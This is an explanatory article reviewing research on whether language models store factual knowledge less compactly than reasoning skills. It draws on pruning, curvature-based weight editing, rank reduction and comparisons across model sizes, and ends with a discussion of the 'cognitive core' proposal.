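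Cheng and colleagues separately measured the stable rank of the weight matrices, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. It is low when one direction dominates. The stable rank kept falling throughout the training on logic but soon levelled off during the other two kinds of preparation. The researchers then tested compressibility directly by pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero.

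| First training material | Accuracy before pruning | Relative loss of accuracy with 40% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 87.4% | 14.4% |
| Bracket languages | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| None | 77.3% | 24.7% |
| Algorithms | 76.8% | 31.6% |

With about a third of its weights removed, the model trained on logic was still as accurate as the unprepared model with all its weights. This is partly because it started ten percentage points ahead, so it is fairer to compare the share of its accuracy that each model lost when weights were removed. The model trained on logic also did better on that measure.

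This fits the claim that better generalisation goes with more compact storage, and pruning tests the weights themselves. But each condition had a single full training run, and the researchers chose the 17 tasks because at least one of the prepared models had reached 80 per cent on them. The models also differed little in general language modelling, despite their differences in accuracy. Those prepared with logic and with bracket languages ended with the same perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, which was only 1 per cent better than the unprepared model's.

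Low rank alone does not explain the resistance to pruning. When training on text began, the attention weights of all the prepared models generally had a lower stable rank than those of the unprepared model, yet the model prepared with algorithms lost the most accuracy when pruned.

Pruning also saves less space than the share of deleted weights suggests, because the file must store the positions of the remaining weights. If a third of the weights are zero in no particular pattern, storing the positions takes about 0.92 bits per original weight. Removing that third shrinks the file by about 28 per cent at 16 bits per weight, but only about 10 per cent at 4 bits.

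## Which weights hold recited text, facts and reasoning

Compressing a whole model cannot show whether its general skills take up less of the weights than the text it has memorised. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by splitting a language model's weight matrices into components, removing some, and checking which abilities suffered. The model almost stopped reciting its training text and reasoned about logic nearly as well as before, but became much worse at arithmetic.

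### Ranking parts of a matrix by curvature

The method ranks components by the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each weight matrix *W*, record the activations **a** that enter it and the gradient **g** of the loss with respect to its output.
2. Average the products **aa**ᵀ to get a matrix *A*, and the products **gg**ᵀ to get a matrix *G*. These are covariances, except that the means stay in.
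3. Find the eigenvectors **v**ⱼ of *A*, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors **u**ᵢ of *G*, with eigenvalues λᵢ. A large μⱼ means that the inputs are often strong in that direction, and a large λᵢ means that the loss is sensitive to the output in that direction.
4. Write *W* as a sum of components **u**ᵢ**v**ⱼᵀ, each a matrix of rank one, multiplied by *C*ᵢⱼ = **u**ᵢᵀ*W***v**ⱼ.
5. Estimate the average curvature along each component as λᵢμⱼ. Keep the components with the highest values until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

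This estimate is called K-FAC. The exact calculation for a matrix of 45 million weights would need a table with about two quadrillion entries.

The share of curvature kept can differ from the share of components kept. If the λs are 9 and 1 and the μs are 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first has 72 per cent of the total, so a rule that keeps 60 per cent of the curvature would keep only one of the four components.

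Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharp, yet this method removes the flattest components. A direction that is sharp for one example can still be among the flattest because the method averages curvature over many examples. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised passages depends on its own direction in the weights, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. The average curvature in each of these directions is 0.1. A direction that all the passages use, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. This is ten times higher, although every passage is far more sensitive to its own direction.

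### Removing recited text and random labels

Merullo and colleagues collected passages that the open model OLMo-2 7B had memorised, meaning that it produced the next 48 tokens exactly when given 64 tokens of the passage. They compared activations on these passages and on ordinary text at the input to the MLP block in layer 22. Activations were 23.1 per cent stronger on memorised passages along the half of the directions with the lowest curvature, and 26 per cent stronger on ordinary text along the tenth with the highest.

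The researchers then edited the two matrices leading into the MLP block in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60 per cent of the curvature. Exact recitation fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent on passages they had not used to choose these settings, and from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent on a separate set of famous quotations. A competing method, which trains the model on a list of passages to forget, left 60 per cent of the quotations intact.

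The edit also worsened prediction on other text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8, an extra loss of about 0.18 nats per token. Suppressing recitation did not require curvature either. Removing the components with the smallest singular values, in a different layer, reduced recitation to 3.0 per cent on the passages and 17.5 per cent on the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5.

The same method gave a cleaner result on images. Merullo and colleagues trained a transformer with 86 million parameters to classify photographs, after giving 10 per cent of the training images random labels that it could only memorise. Keeping 75 per cent of the curvature in the first and last layers had these effects:

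| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images given their random label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The network still had the general knowledge to classify most of the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels had been overriding it. Truncation by singular values removed as many random labels but recovered fewer true ones (58.9 per cent). Stronger weight decay during training generally separated high- and low-curvature components more sharply, consistent with its role in grokking.

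### Why arithmetic suffers too

Merullo and colleagues also gave the edited language model a wide range of standard tests. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Formal fallacies | 54.0% | 52.0% | 96% |
| Trivia questions with the source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
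| School mathematics problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

The last column can make a skill look more robust than it is. In the formal fallacies test, the model judges whether an argument is valid, so guessing scores 50 per cent. A fall from 54 to 52 therefore halves the model's lead over guessing. The Boolean result is more convincing because the model started well above chance and improved. On the two sets of trivia questions, the model kept most of its ability to find an answer in a text but lost more of its ability to remember one.

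Arithmetic doesn't fit well with the simple claim that general rules and memorised cases occupy different parts of the weights. It follows rules, yet the edit damaged it more than it damaged factual recall. In one problem, three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model worked out all three numbers and set up the addition correctly, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

One explanation is that the model has memorised many sums or relies on narrow shortcuts. Another is that it has a precise circuit for addition that it doesn't use for most text. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right.

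A compact circuit can have a low average curvature if the model rarely uses it. If one token in 10,000 depends on an addition circuit, and the curvature for those tokens is 100, the average is 0.01. The method would then remove the circuit even if it took very few bits to describe. The method separates widely used weights from rarely used ones, and the rarely used ones can include weights that hold a rule.

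The results for facts fit this reading. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed after the edit, while accuracy on the link between companies and their chief executives fell by 78 per cent, although both are stored facts that don't follow from a rule.

The choice of text for measuring curvature should therefore matter, as the choice of images did in a study of smaller networks. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained image classifiers with 10 per cent wrong labels and calculated the curvature of each layer exactly. When they used only correctly labelled images, the directions of highest curvature across the network favoured the true task over the wrong labels. This separation disappeared for the network as a whole when they included mislabelled images, though some remained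 in individual layers.

How well the two kinds of image could be separated also depended on the layer. In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues added 500 images of random noise with random labels. Keeping about 45 directions in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on real photographs but less than 30 per cent on the noise. A standard network of this design has 432 weights in that layer, so general image recognition needed only about a tenth of its directions. In the last layer, the top 5 per cent of directions held nearly everything the network needed for both kinds of image, and no cut-off separated them.

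A useful next test would be to measure curvature in language models on arithmetic text. If a few components accounted for most of the curvature and were enough to solve new sums, arithmetic would be a compact skill that ordinary text rarely needs. If new sums still needed many components, the models would more likely be relying on stored answers or narrow shortcuts.

### Pruning facts before skills

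Pruning gives a more direct count of the weights a skill needs. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the largest share of weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5 per cent of its original value.

| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Answering questions from memory | 30–40% |
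| Answering questions from a supplied text | 50–60% |
| Following a supplied text that contradicts known facts | 70% |
| Learning to classify points from 32 examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

The third task shows that the models were using the text, since answering from memory would have been wrong. The classification result also held when the researchers made the task harder, so it wasn't just because the task was easy enough for any damaged model to do.

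Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, whereas one small mechanism can learn many different patterns from a prompt. This is close to the claim that generalising knowledge is stored more compactly. But copying an answer from a text and sorting points into classes are simpler skills than solving a long problem.

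Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, pruned models trained to reason at length before answering. The table gives results for one of these models, with 70 billion parameters. The factual questions require linking several facts from memory, and are scored by how much the wording of the answer overlaps with that of the correct one. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition.

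| Weights removed | Facts from memory | AIME 2024 | Formal logic | Ordering events in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.8 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 21.4 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 13.8 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 12.8 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

Pruning damaged factual recall first, as in the earlier experiments, but competition mathematics declined soon after. Each result comes from a single run, and AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop from 63.3 to 56.7 amounts to two problems. In a second model, with 32 billion parameters, mathematics declined first. Removing half its weights cut its AIME score from 66.7 to 30.0 but left its factual score practically unchanged at 9.3. However, it had answered only 1 per cent of the factual questions exactly right before pruning, so it had little factual knowledge to lose.

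Hard reasoning can fail early in pruning even if each step is only slightly damaged. A model that gets each step right 99.8 per cent of the time completes a 200-step chain without error in 67 per cent of attempts, but this drops to 13 per cent if its accuracy per step falls to 99 per cent. A steep fall in accuracy on long problems is therefore poor evidence of how many weights the underlying skill needs.

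The pruning method also matters. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (Lucas, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) found that pruning harms reasoning models more than it harms models on ordinary language tasks. Pruning can even make reasoning models slower, because they write longer chains of reasoning, and their answers still get worse. Standard methods choose which weights to remove by trying to preserve the network's activations on input text, but a reasoning model spends most of its time on text it has written itself. Performance improved considerably when Lucas and colleagues added the model's own reasoning to the text used for pruning, so some of the loss came from removing the wrong weights.

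Zhang and colleagues also looked for the matrices that matter most for reasoning. In a model with 8 billion parameters, rounding one MLP matrix in the last layer to 3 bits lowered average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 65.2 to 48.9 per cent, although the matrix holds only 0.7 per cent of the weights. They take this as evidence that the matrix is one of the most important components. But rounding the corresponding matrix in the first layer, which their method ranked lowest of its kind, lowered accuracy almost as much, to 50.5 per cent. Every computation passes through both layers, so damage there could harm all the model's abilities, not just reasoning.

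### When a lower rank improves recall

Removing the weakest components of a model's weights can make its recall of facts much better. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) replaced a single matrix in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with a version that kept only its largest singular values. Accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from 13.1 to 24.0 per cent without further training. This is evidence against the idea that facts generally sit in the weakest components, because removing those components should then always make recall worse.

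The largest gains were for facts that rarely appeared in the training text, the opposite of Merullo and colleagues' result. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components, the model tended to produce common words like "the", or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the small components add noise that can drown out a correct but weakly stored answer.

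The two results conflict less than they appear to. Sharma and colleagues tried many layers, matrices and degrees of rank reduction, and kept the combination that most improved accuracy on a sample of the same questions. Merullo and colleagues chose their edit to suppress recitation. The two papers also rank components differently, and a component with a small singular value can still strongly affect the loss. Sharma and colleagues found a much smaller gain in Llama 2, from 35.6 to 37.6 per cent, and reducing the rank of early MLP layers generally did harm. Still, their experiment rules out a general rule that facts, or even rare facts, are stored in the small components.

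### Small and large models of one family

Comparing models of different sizes avoids the damage that pruning and editing cause. Jin and colleagues compared models from the OPT family, which were all trained on the same amount of text. On questions answered from memory, the model with 13 billion parameters was more than 5 per cent less accurate than the one with 30 billion. On questions with a supplied text, models could be as small as 6.7 billion parameters before accuracy fell that far.

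Zhang and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for reasoning, using two Llama models trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

| Test | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 79.8 | 71.9 | 90% |
| Ordering events in time | 99.9 | 81.5 | 82% |
| AIME 2024 | 65.6 | 42.2 | 64% |
| Facts from memory | 21.6 | 4.4 | 21% |

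The smaller model kept most of the larger related model's reasoning performance but only a fifth of its score on facts. Guessing raises the scores on logic and on ordering events, but not on AIME, where the smaller model still kept nearly two thirds of the larger model's score.

Developers' reports also show that factual recall depends on model size. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model scored 16.8 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and the smaller one scored 6.7 per cent. On questions about people, they scored 29.8 and 15.5 per cent. OpenAI attributes such gaps to smaller models having less world knowledge. In *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, a set of open models scored anywhere from 0 to 73 per cent on AIME 2026, but all scored between 1.4 and 5.0 per cent on a version of SimpleQA. Training can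 evidently produce very different levels of mathematical skill in models that all recall few obscure facts.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, tested 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters by asking them for scholarly references on 24 topics and checking whether the references were real. Within three of the four model families, a tenfold increase in model size raised the quality of the references by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tenfold increase in the number of publications on the topic raised it by about 0.08. Size and topic together explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality.

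Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models on facts of increasing obscurity and found that accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91). This close fit is partly built in, because Li designed the test by dropping questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. Li's more telling result is that newer models knew hardly more than older ones of the same size. Their accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, an increase that could be due to chance. If factual knowledge had become more compact at the rate earlier work reports for general capabilities, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

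Li concludes that skills can be compressed but facts cannot. The experiment supports the claim about facts, but Li did not test reasoning, so the claim about skills rests on the earlier work.

A model can also fail to recall a fact that it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reported that, in the Gemma 3 family, the share of tested facts that the model had not stored fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. In the larger models, more of the errors involved facts that the model had stored but could not retrieve. The strongest models tested had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when answering directly. When they reasoned first, this fell to 11 or 12 per cent. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) likewise found that reasoning helps models retrieve facts, and that less capable models benefit more. A model that can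 no longer recall facts after pruning may therefore still have them in its weights but have lost a way of retrieving them.

### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who previously worked at OpenAI and Tesla, has proposed deliberately separating a model's knowledge from its reasoning. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested removing much of what a model knows and keeping a "cognitive core" of problem-solving strategies, perhaps as small as a billion parameters. The model would look up facts when it needed them.

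The evidence supports only part of this conjecture. Factual recall depends more on model size than logic or reading does, and reading needs few parameters. In *ReportQA* (2026), models from one family answered questions about medical reports they were given. The model with 0.8 billion parameters answered about 70 per cent correctly, and those with 4 and 9 billion answered more than 95 per cent correctly.

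However, none of these experiments isolated a core. Removing 60 per cent of a 13-billion-parameter model leaves about 5 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter reasoning model solved no AIME problems when pruned that much. Merullo and colleagues edited only three layers and did not make the model smaller. The loss of arithmetic also suggests that a method that discards whatever ordinary text rarely uses could discard specialised skills along with trivia. These results do not set a lower limit on the size of a core, because a small model trained from the start might do better than a large one cut down.

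Training a small reasoning model may also require a large one. In a 2024 post quoted by Simon Willison, Karpathy argued that models must get larger before they can get smaller, because ordinary text mixes knowledge with examples of thinking, and large models are needed to rewrite it. The 8-billion-parameter model above fits this argument, since it learned from reasoning generated by a 671-billion-parameter model.

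Sean Goedecke doubts that reasoning and memorisation can be fully separated. A model may be able to use a technique only because it remembers examples of it, and good reasoning may need broad abstractions that small models lack. In small-scale experiments by Bernstein and colleagues, the separation was only partial. They trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt, and continued until the networks had memorised the training rules and become worse at new ones. Keeping only the high-curvature directions of one MLP layer recovered about half of the performance lost on new rules. The same edit to the attention layer in that block made the networks worse at both the training rules and new ones.
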